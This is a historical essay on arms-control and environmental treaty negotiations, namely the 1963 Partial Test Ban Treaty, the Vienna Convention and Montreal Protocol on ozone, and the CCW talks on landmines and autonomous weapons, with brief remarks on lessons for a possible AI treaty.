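In early 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that all three nuclear powers stop testing, and at the end of March it announced that it would stop on its own. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to have scientists from both sides study whether a ban was verifiable. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and examined air sampling and acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic signals. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

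They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide when a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection. Even so, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year. Talks on a permanent ban began on October 31, 1958, and all three countries then observed a moratorium for almost three years.

The main problem was underground testing, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. New American data suggested that the experts had underestimated this problem. The data later turned out to be wrong, but by then they had strengthened opponents of a ban in the Pentagon and the Senate. Negotiators still agreed on some articles one by one. *A-Test Ban Treaty* (1959), a December report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described agreement on a preparatory commission for the future control organization as the first part of the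 treaty text approved since May 8.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had come close to a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the rest. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and they were due to meet in Paris in May. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement. The Soviet Union broke the existing testing moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

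For much of this time, the dispute was about how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The United States wanted about 20, which would have covered a fifth of the unidentified seismic events. The Soviet Union would accept three, then none from late 1961, then two or three again at the end of 1962. By then the United States had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five, but the two sides did not reach agreement on a number.

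Part of the reason was a misunderstanding. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two informal talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side thought he had offered two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December accepting the supposed offer. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it.

Even a compromise might not have been enough, because the two governments disagreed about what inspections were for. Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. Khrushchev called them spying and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out that "we were in a relatively weak position". The same concern for secrecy had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, although a few foreign seismologists threatened Soviet secrecy much less than an international owner of every uranium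 mine would have.

### Two drafts on the same day

On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain submitted two complete draft treaties to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. One banned all tests, and the other only those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Dean explained both clause by clause the next day, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962).

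The comprehensive draft required a new organization. A commission of fifteen members, four from each bloc and seven from other countries, would supervise a worldwide network of detection stations. Its executive officer would certify which seismic events were eligible for inspection, up to a yearly quota that the governments had not yet agreed on. Dean offered many concessions on how inspections would work. Inspectors could travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet pilots, and Soviet observers could accompany them throughout.

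The partial draft, which the UN library catalogs as the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962), is four pages long and creates no organization. Kennedy and Macmillan had stated, in a text that the American Presidency Project reproduces, that governments could verify this kind of ban without on-site inspections. Dean predicted that it "would not take long to negotiate and put into effect". He also insisted that it was no substitute for a full ban, although he was offering it as an alternative.

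The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, turned down both drafts at the same meeting. He said national equipment had detected every test so far, underground ones included, and that neither side had accused the other of cheating during the moratorium. (American officials had in fact worried about secret Soviet tests in 1961.) He objected to the partial treaty because it would make underground testing legal, give a false impression of progress, and speed up the arms race.

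Joseph Godber, the British delegate, replied that banning the other three kinds of test would not make underground tests any more legal than they already were. If anything, he said, the world would condemn underground tests more once they were the only ones left.

The United States had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959 and 1961, but the full text of August 1962 let Soviet officials examine the terms line by line. They could also see from it that the West would settle for less than a full ban. A fallback text always has this drawback, since an opponent who knows about it has less reason to concede anything on the first choice. Here the drawback was probably small, because the Soviet Union had withdrawn its acceptance of inspections nine months earlier.

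### The missile crisis and the hotline

Scientists made one more attempt to save the comprehensive ban at the September 1962 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, a track-two dialogue that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. American and Soviet participants endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could record events inside a country without foreign staff. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he found this encouraging. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought inspections would still be necessary because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev that monitoring would take far more than the two or three stations he had in mind. Both leaders took the Pugwash proposal seriously, but it did not settle their technical disagreement.

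The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In their last messages of the crisis, Khrushchev and Kennedy both called for progress on arms control. Yet their governments spent the next few months disputing Dean's numbers, and even a crisis this serious did not lead either of them to change its position on inspections.

The crisis did lead quickly to a smaller agreement. On June 20, 1963, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up the "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between their capitals that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup. It opened on August 30. The idea was several years old. The American strategist Thomas Schelling had argued for such a link, and in 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had called for one in an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev. The United States had also included better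 communication between governments in its disarmament proposals of 1961 and 1962. During the crisis, urgent letters had taken hours to arrive, and these delays were far more persuasive than Gorkin's appeal.

The two sides signed the memorandum about eight months after the crisis. It required no inspections or legislation, and neither side gave up any weapon. Like the later convention on nuclear accidents, it gave governments a channel without obliging them to use it honestly. Earlier proposals had made the idea familiar, but governments might have agreed almost as fast without them, because the agreement required so little.

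Kennedy's speech at American University on June 10 did more for the test ban. After a preparatory exchange of secret messages with Macmillan and Khrushchev, he called for less hostility toward the Soviet Union and a fresh start to the talks. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban limited to the three environments, so the Soviet Union had decided the main point before the final talks began.

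### Ten days in Moscow

Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham began negotiating in Moscow on July 15, 1963. Kennedy had told Harriman to seek the widest ban he could get, but Khrushchev said at once that he would allow no inspections, not even the two or three he had accepted before. The delegations then turned to the partial ban.

Each side had a draft, and the JFK Library holds both in a folder on the Harriman mission, *Meetings with the President* (1963). The Soviet side accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except on peaceful explosions and withdrawal. On July 17, 1963, the United States dropped its clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for Soviet agreement that a party could withdraw.

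| Subject | Western partial draft, August 1962 | Treaty signed in August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Where tests are banned | Atmosphere, outer space, under water | The same |
| Underground tests | Allowed unless radioactive debris leaves the state's territory | The same, without prejudice to a later ban on all tests |
| Peaceful explosions in the three environments | Allowed if the parties agreed to them | Banned |
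| Grounds for withdrawal | A violation, or a dangerous test by an outside state or an unknown one | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests |
| Procedure for withdrawal | The state asks for a conference and explains its reasons there | The state gives three months' notice |
| When the ban begins | On a cut-off date still to be agreed | On entry into force |
| International inspections | None | None |

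The change on peaceful explosions appears in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, which extends the ban to "any other nuclear explosion". The wording on a later full ban gave Moscow a partial answer to its own complaint that the treaty would make underground tests respectable. The amendment clause shows how far the negotiators had moved from Baruch's approach, because it let each of the three original parties keep a veto. Amendments need a majority of all parties, including all three original ones, according to the Centre for International Law's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963).

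The negotiators spent much of the remaining time on matters outside the draft. The Soviet Union wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but eventually agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. Harriman raised the spread of nuclear weapons, as instructed, but dropped the subject when his hosts showed no interest. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Harriman's telegrams records that Khrushchev also agreed to remove France from the list of original parties in the Soviet draft. The three delegations initialed the treaty on July 25, and their governments signed it on August 5.

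The partial ban could be agreed in days mainly because it dropped the demand for on-site inspections, the one demand that had blocked agreement for five years. Each government could watch for foreign tests with instruments on its own territory, at sea or in aircraft, so nobody had to negotiate a commission, staff, budget or inspection quota. Scientists from both sides had jointly concluded in 1958 that such monitoring was feasible for explosions in the atmosphere. Nuclear tests were unusually easy to verify from outside, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI would be harder.

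The draft explains less, because it was just as ready in August 1962, when Kuznetsov rejected it within a day. Soviet policy changed over the following eleven months. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was developing a bomb and had begun to quarrel openly with Moscow. The Soviet government also worried about West Germany obtaining nuclear weapons, and both powers had just finished large series of tests. This fits the view that governments agree when their interests match, and Khrushchev's change of mind enlarged the Soviet win-set.

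The text still saved time. Soviet officials had studied it and knew their objections, so the delegations resolved them in three days. Without it, they could probably have written a treaty this short in a few weeks. But the talks took place during an unusually friendly month, and a few extra weeks would have left more time for the Soviets to make the non-aggression pact a condition or for another incident like the U-2.

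### Winning the Senate

The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were the greatest threat to its approval. In April 1963 they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could preserve American superiority. If they had testified against the treaty, it would have failed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Harriman assured them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war or stop underground tests. The Chiefs approved it on condition that the administration continue testing underground and improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

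Kennedy sought support for the treaty from both parties and sent several senators to the signing in Moscow. Outside the government, the editor Norman Cousins helped organize a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which placed advertisements and recruited supporters from business, churches, trade unions and science. In Louis Harris polls, unqualified support rose from about half of Americans in July to about four fifths in September. The physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's leading scientific opponent, had little success. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, and it entered into force on October 10, less than a year after the missile crisis.

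It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to this. Most of the rise in the polls came after the governments had agreed, so at least part of it was probably a response to the treaty, to Kennedy's support for it and to the absence of strong military opposition. The years of work on fallout matter more, because they gave people a reason to want this particular treaty well before they saw it. The Chiefs did not share the public's concern about fallout, and the administration won them over by promising more of the tests that the treaty allowed.

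### The tests move underground

That promise supports the main objection to the treaty. By the time of the Senate vote, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing larger underground tests. Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground testing routine. Kuznetsov's 1962 forecast was more accurate than Godber's, since international condemnation of underground tests did not grow much after the superpowers gave up all other tests. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and in 2003 Burr and Montford noted that the United States and other major powers had yet to ratify it. France and China, which did not sign the 1963 treaty, continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

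Whether the partial ban delayed a full one depends on what would have happened without it. By July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing all inspections, and the Senate would almost certainly have rejected a full ban without them. The realistic alternative to the partial ban that summer was more atmospheric testing. A study that the US National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths, and Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health.

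The objection is stronger for the years after 1963. Parents who worried about strontium-90 in milk no longer had that reason to want a test ban once the explosions went underground. Fewer people still wanted a full ban, and they were mostly concerned with the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. The preamble committed the parties to continue negotiating toward an end to all tests, but it set no date and no penalty for failing to negotiate. A deadline or a review conference in the treaty might have kept some pressure on the parties, though the Joint Chiefs would have had good reason to oppose either.

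## The ozone layer: from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1987

As with the 1963 test ban, governments negotiating over the ozone layer at first settled for much less than some of them wanted. But they set a date for further talks and later agreed that a majority could tighten the limits. In March 1985 they signed a convention that limited no chemicals. In September 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and by the end of 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to end almost all production of them.

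### The risk and two rival drafts

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published this theory in 1974. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so when there is less of it, more radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and can damage crops and marine life. CFCs last for decades, so chlorine can keep building up in the atmosphere even while CFC production falls, as it did in the early 1980s.

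In 1981 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a working group to draft a convention. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed a full text at its first meeting, in January 1982, and later added draft controls on CFCs. After seven meetings the group had a nearly finished convention, but UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) gave governments two rival versions of the control article in the accompanying protocol.

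The Toronto Group (Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States) proposed one version, which offered each country a choice of four measures. Three required cuts of at least 70 percent in the use of CFCs in aerosols, and the fourth required a 20 percent cut across all uses. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, proposed a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and a cap on the capacity of CFC factories.

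Each side proposed roughly what it had already done. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and the European Community had capped its CFC production capacity. Either draft would therefore have required little change from its sponsors and more from the other side.

But each side's criticism of the other was sound. The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) pointed out that between 1976 and 1983 the main producers' sales for aerosols had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while sales for other uses had risen from 318,000 to 433,000. If that growth continued, an aerosol ban would only postpone the problem. The American expert objected that the European cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before production reached it. The Commission's own figures support him, since European factories were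 running at about 65 percent of capacity and could have increased output by half without exceeding the cap.

The risk was also still a forecast. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who directed UNEP, told the working group in January 1985 that measurements had not yet shown a significant loss of ozone attributable to human activity.

### A convention and a date

Governments met in Vienna from March 18 to 22, 1985. They seem to have expected not to agree on the protocol there, because UNEP's *Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), which provided for more talks, is dated the first day of the conference. They adopted the resolution together with the convention on the last day.

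UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) contains both the convention and a resolution on a protocol. The convention commits its parties to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". It also creates a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, and sets rules for adopting and amending protocols. The resolution asked for a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls and for a new working group. It also authorized Tolba to call a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987".

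European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were unenthusiastic. The resolution passed with help from Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany inside the Community, and from Tolba, who gathered support among developing countries, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. Japan stated for the record that governments should wait for further scientific results before deciding whether to continue work on a protocol.

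The resolution mattered more than the convention's legal force. The convention needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, and Peter Montague counted only eight in an environmental newsletter in February 1987. It entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol, but the resolution had allowed work to continue in the meantime. The convention saved the negotiators some drafting, since the protocol relies on its rules for amendments and withdrawal. Some proposals for an AI treaty also start with a framework convention, and the risk is that governments will sign it and go no further. In 1985, governments reduced that risk by setting the date and the program of work for the next stage before they left Vienna.

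### Scientists, officials and industry in 1986

About 150 scientists prepared a joint assessment of ozone science, published in 1986 and sponsored by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, the European Commission and other bodies. Before that, governments had relied mainly on national reports, whose forecasts kept changing. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 percent, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

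Once the assessment was out, the Community could no longer use it as a reason to wait, and it could hardly dismiss a document the European Commission had helped to sponsor. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), the Commission had given the coming assessment as a reason for postponing a full review of its CFC policy. The Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) promised the review for the second half of 1986, in time for the protocol talks. EU Monitor's *COM(1986)602* (1986) gives November 24, one week before the talks opened, as the date of the decision authorizing the Commission to negotiate.

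The workshop requested by the Vienna resolution met twice, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September. Benedick, who chaired the second meeting, told participants they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. Experts from the Soviet Union, China, India, Brazil and Japan attended, along with industry groups.

UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarizes the papers. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, modeled limits on production and on particular uses and found that neither would adequately restrain the buildup of chlorine, which undercut both drafts of 1985. The speaker for the European aerosol industry said that controls on a single source would be less effective in the long run than overall controls, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation found that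 early cuts were worth their cost if ozone depletion was likely, but that waiting was cheaper otherwise. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that limiting ozone loss to 1 or 2 percent at 50 degrees north would require emissions below their 1980 level.

The workshops probably did more to settle the form of controls than to persuade anyone that controls were necessary. At a UNEP planning meeting in London in September 1985, a senior British official had already said that nobody questioned the need to control CFCs any longer and that governments disagreed only about how. In December 1986 the European Community supplied "model articles" at UNEP's request, with a warning that they did not necessarily represent its position (European Community, 1986).

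American industry changed its position in September 1986, the month of the Leesburg meeting. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the lobby of American producers and users, accepted an international limit on the growth of production capacity. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* notes that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had at first refused to admit there was a problem. DuPont soon went further than the Alliance and supported a limit on worldwide emissions. It also indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

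American companies had a strong commercial motive to support an international limit on CFCs. They faced the prospect of new rules in the United States alone, which would have left their foreign competitors free to expand. An international limit would at least bind those competitors too. The companies' change of position removed the most powerful domestic opponents of a treaty, and so enlarged the American win-set. It also made it harder for European producers to argue that nobody could replace CFCs. But DuPont did not accept an end to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the Montreal conference.

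### From a 20 percent cut to 50 percent

Formal talks opened in Geneva on December 1, 1986. The United States wanted to freeze CFC production and eventually eliminate it. The European Community preferred much weaker controls, and for several months scientists appeared to disagree about what different controls would achieve. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), Tolba raised this problem at the April session and reported that modelers meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, had since reached a consensus on nine control scenarios. Negotiators could then debate cuts without each citing a different model.

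By the end of that session, experts from more than 30 countries had agreed in principle on a freeze at 1986 levels and a 20 percent cut by 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the American experts thought this was too little.

Tolba held informal consultations in Brussels at the end of June and then put his own figures into the rolling text. A footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) states that he inserted every number in the control article. The freeze and the 20 percent cut were unbracketed. He also added a second cut, to 50 percent of 1986 levels, and bracketed only its date, eight or ten years after entry into force. This was close to a chair's text on the most difficult article, so governments could react to a 50 percent cut without any of them having to propose it as a concession. A freeze on halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers,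 was still entirely in brackets.

The conference in Montreal lasted three days. On September 16, 1987, 24 states and the Community signed the protocol, and the Soviet Union signed in December. The comparison below uses the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

| Subject | Toronto Group, 1985 | European Community, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
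|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | CFCs | Two CFCs | Five CFCs and three halons |
| Limits on use | A choice of large cuts in aerosols within six years, or 20 percent off all uses within four | 30 percent off aerosols within two years | CFCs frozen at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998; halons frozen from 1992 |
| Limits on production | A capacity cap in one option | A capacity cap | The same freezes and cuts, with a small extra allowance |
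| Developing countries | Undecided | Relaxed limits for vital needs | A ten-year delay for countries using less than 0.3 kg per person |

The first cut closely resembles the Toronto Group's fourth option, which nobody treated as the main proposal in 1985. The Commission objected then that this option would limit what a country used but not what it made for export, whereas the protocol limits both. Most of the protocol's formula was therefore already in two drafts that governments had failed to reconcile, which is good evidence that a negotiated text can be valuable even after states shelve it. The second cut did not come from the 1985 drafts.

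Negotiators also added trade rules to discourage states from staying out. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside it. The protocol could take effect only once at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The nuclear accident conventions had needed only three states, but a CFC treaty without the large producers would have been useless. Enough parties ratified in time for the protocol to take effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

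The final terms for developing countries were more generous than either of the bracketed options in July, which had set the threshold at 0.1 or 0.2 kg per person. They still did not persuade China or India, which were not among the members that Britain listed in March 1990 and joined only after the parties had agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

### Did the experts bring it about?

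The most influential explanation of the protocol attributes it to experts. In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, an article in the same journal issue, he argued that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, spread it among governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. In his account, some members held positions of influence, and the community also persuaded other decision-makers. It had its greatest effect through the US government and DuPont, whose changed positions altered the choices open to everyone else.

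Much of the record supports Haas. Experts narrowed disagreement through the assessment, the workshops and the Würzburg meeting before officials bargained. But his definition of the epistemic community makes his claim hard to test. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people he had in mind, includes Rowland and Molina, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who negotiated the treaty belonged to the community, the claim that it influenced the negotiation is partly true by definition.

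In *Ozone Discourses*, Karen Litfin studied the same events and put more weight on how people framed and interpreted scientific knowledge. *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on the India Environment Portal, describes her argument that the competition between bodies of knowledge was decisive, and that knowledge and power shaped each other. The people who decide which risks to count, and over how many years, can favor one policy over another without disputing any of the scientific findings.

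The 1985 quarrel fits Litfin's view well. Both sides accepted a new finding that ozone might decline very rapidly once chlorine passed a critical level, but the Americans took it as a reason to cut emissions immediately and the Commission took it as a reason to cap long-term growth. The Commission cited a paper by Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy, the last two of whom appear on Haas's chart of the community. The European chemical industry also used calculations by the Belgian modeler Guy Brasseur to describe the threat as distant, while Hoffman at the EPA drew on a Brasseur model to argue for deep cuts. In his paper, Hoffman translated a 1 percent loss of ozone into 20,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, which made a small percentage sound much more serious.

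Shared causal beliefs did not produce a shared policy in 1985. Haas's account fits 1986 and 1987 better, when experts compared policies and agreed on what each would do to the atmosphere. This elite consensus was narrower than agreement that CFCs were dangerous, and probably more useful.

### Cheap cuts and expected substitutes

Neither argument about knowledge explains why the treaty was affordable. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) emphasizes that the solution to ozone depletion was mainly technological, which gave companies a central role. He accepts that regulation pushed firms to innovate but considers this only part of the explanation, because governments depended on what firms were able and willing to make.

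The early cuts were also cheapest for some of the countries that had resisted them. In a study for the US Department of Energy, Pacific Northwest Laboratory noted that other countries might meet these cuts simply by restricting aerosols, as the United States had already done. Aerosols still accounted for about a third of the main producers' CFC sales in 1983, so eliminating them would have more than covered the first cut of 20 percent across the industry as a whole.

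Cheap aerosol substitutes cannot explain the timing, though. Canada's expert had pointed out in January 1985 that effective alternatives for spray cans cost even less than CFCs, and the Community still refused large cuts. When governments signed in 1987, substitutes for refrigeration and foam were more expensive or not yet commercially available. But by then people expected that companies could develop them, and the treaty strengthened that expectation by guaranteeing a market. Preparation seems to have changed what some governments and firms took their interests to be, which the rival claim about matching interests does not allow for. Even so, DuPont's fear of American regulation probably did more to change its position than anything it learned at a workshop.

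### How far the ozone hole mattered

In October 1984 a British team led by Joseph Farman detected a 40 percent loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring. Atmospheric models had not predicted anything like it. The team published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, and NASA's satellite images confirmed it that August.

Governments had already arranged the workshop and aimed for a conference in 1987 before they read Farman's paper, so the ozone hole did not trigger the Montreal Protocol as Chernobyl triggered the accident conventions. Negotiators also avoided basing the protocol on the hole, because scientists did not yet know whether CFCs, unusual air movements or the solar cycle had caused it. The preamble says only that emissions "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer, and does not mention Antarctica. An expedition produced strong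 evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole at the end of September 1987, two weeks after the signing.

The hole could still have influenced the negotiators without appearing in the text. It showed that ozone could disappear much faster than the models predicted, which made their forecasts of slow, distant loss less reassuring. It also gave the public a picture of a problem previously known mostly from calculations. This may help explain why governments that could not agree on a 20 percent cut in 1985 accepted a 50 percent cut in 1987.

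The timing suggests that the ozone hole's effect on the negotiations was limited, or at least slow. Almost two years after Farman's paper, the April 1987 session had still gone no further than a 20 percent cut. The hole probably drew attention to the issue and strengthened those who already wanted large cuts, but the American position, Tolba's figures and the approaching deadline also pushed toward large cuts that summer, and nobody can separate these effects with much confidence.

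### Tightening the limits by vote

The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but the protocol's most valuable feature was a procedure for changing them. Under Article 6, expert panels report to the parties before a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Under Article 2, the parties can then adjust the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already covered. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it represents at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals.

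An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. Adding new chemicals requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. The drafters also made it harder to cancel the largest cut, 50 percent, than to tighten the limits, because cancelling it required a two-thirds majority representing two thirds of consumption.

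The parties used the procedure almost immediately. In London in June 1990, they agreed to end production and consumption of the original CFCs by 2000, with exceptions for developing countries. This change took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, which meant a nearly complete ban two years before the protocol had originally required a cut of half. That adjustment took effect in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

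The clause spared the parties years of ratification, but they still had to want stricter limits. By 1990 they had much better evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and companies were developing substitutes. A weaker first treaty could easily have reduced the pressure for a stronger one, as the partial test ban did. But the scheduled reviews had governments revisit the subject while evidence of the damage was growing and the cost of acting was falling.

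The United States was slow to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, because users lacked good substitutes. The adjustments recorded in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) took effect in less than nine months and required industrial countries to stop most uses of the pesticide by 2005. American farmers argued that the alternatives were inadequate, and their government obtained exemptions for about a decade after the deadline.

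## Landmines and autonomous weapons: leaving or staying in a forum that needs consensus

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can outvote a reluctant member to tighten its limits, but most arms control forums don't give a majority that power. Talks on landmines and on autonomous weapons both began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Any party to the CCW can block a decision. Supporters of a landmine ban left this forum in 1996 and had a treaty within a year, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons stayed, and in November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks, they still had no mandate to negotiate one.

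### How consensus works in practice

In a forum that works by consensus, a chair who thinks a text is ready asks whether any state objects. If none does, the states adopt it without a vote. A government that dislikes the text can still let it through and state for the record that it will interpret it narrowly. But a single objection blocks the decision, and the objecting state need not give a reason or propose an alternative.

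The consensus rule affects the bargaining long before the chair asks that question. Supporters of a strong text know they must satisfy the least willing state, so they tend to weaken the text, hoping to win it over. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the likely result as the lowest common denominator. Supporters also cannot tell when they have conceded enough, because the holdout can accept each concession and then ask for another.

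Procedure needs consensus too. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to begin the CCW's November 2026 conference by objecting to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did block the agenda on the first day. A state can use up much of a five-day conference in this way without discussing weapons at all. (Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his accounts of who obstructed what need some caution.)

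Governments keep the consensus rule because military powers are more willing to join a forum where nobody can outvote them, and a limit those powers have accepted covers the largest arsenals. Consensus has also produced five protocols, though none since 2003. In October 1995, CCW parties banned blinding laser weapons at the same conference where they failed to agree on landmines. The United States had dropped its resistance only weeks earlier, and no army yet depended on such lasers.

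### A weak protocol on landmines

In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that landmines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. A 1980 CCW protocol already restricted mines, but it did not apply to civil wars, where armies and rebels were laying many of them. France asked for a review in 1993, and experts spent much of 1994 preparing it. The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and finished in Geneva on May 3, 1996.

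The amended protocol covers civil wars. It requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days. Soldiers may lay longer-lived mines only in marked and monitored areas. But the protocol still allows armies to make and use anti-personnel mines, and it let governments postpone the detection and self-destruction rules for nine years. China, India, Pakistan and Russia were among the states that still relied on cheap, long-lived mines, and because decisions required consensus, the other states had to accommodate them.

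By then about forty governments supported a complete ban. They could not get one through the CCW, however good their draft, so some of their diplomats began to discuss meeting elsewhere.

### Canada's invitation and Austria's drafts

Fifty states sent delegations to an October 1996 conference in Ottawa that was supposed to produce a declaration and a plan of action. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it on October 5 by inviting governments to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. He had told the campaigners in advance but very few of the governments in the room, and several governments were annoyed. The invitation set a public deadline without any forum's approval, and opponents could not block it.

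Austria had brought a preliminary draft treaty to Ottawa. Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium, Mexico, South Africa and a few others formed a core group and divided the work. Austria collected comments from 111 states in Vienna in February 1997 and issued a new draft in March. Delegations from about 120 states discussed verification in Bonn in April, and another Austrian draft followed in May. In Brussels in June, 97 governments signed a declaration that they wanted a complete ban by December and would negotiate from the Austrian text.

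Delegations could criticize each draft, but Austria decided what went into the next one, so an opponent could not fill the text with square brackets as it could with a rolling text.

The Ottawa drafters reused work from the failed talks in Geneva. The 1996 protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched it. The drafters kept most of that definition but dropped "primarily", because a government might have used the word to keep mines that officially had another purpose.

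The United States announced in January 1997 that it would seek a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Britain and France preferred that forum too. The conference got no further than appointing a coordinator, and Britain and France joined the Ottawa process after elections that spring brought new governments to power in both countries. Axworthy's deadline probably helped, because it made the lack of progress in Geneva obvious within months. But a core group could not have arranged the changes of government.

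### Oslo, September 1997

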